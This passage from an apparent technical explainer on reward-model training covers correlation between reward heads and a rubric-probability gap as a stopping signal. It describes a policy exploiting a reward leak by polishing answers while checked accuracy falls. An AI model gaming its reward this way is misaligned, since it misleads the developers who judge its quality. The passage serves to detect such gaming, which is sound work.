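| Vary little in accuracy | 0.3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Are nearly all equally polished | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The leak is 0.5 in every row, but the correlation between the heads rises when the policy's answers become more alike in accuracy and falls when the policy has learned to polish every answer. The last row is the most misleading, because the heads look almost independent just after the policy has finished exploiting the leak. A sudden rise or fall in the correlation is a reason to check the average scores and repeat the controlled edits, but a stable or falling correlation isn't evidence that the heads are working.

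Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal that requires no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns them with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks. In their four main runs, this gap tracked the panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when quality had stopped improving.

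That makes the gap useful for deciding when to stop, at least for a policy trained on written criteria. It hasn't been tested with a multi-head model, where the developer would first have to describe in words what each head should measure. A policy could also learn that description well and still get its facts wrong, as the policy trained with the stronger judge did. If checked accuracy falls, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the decline and collect new accuracy ratings for the kinds of answer the policy had started to produce.
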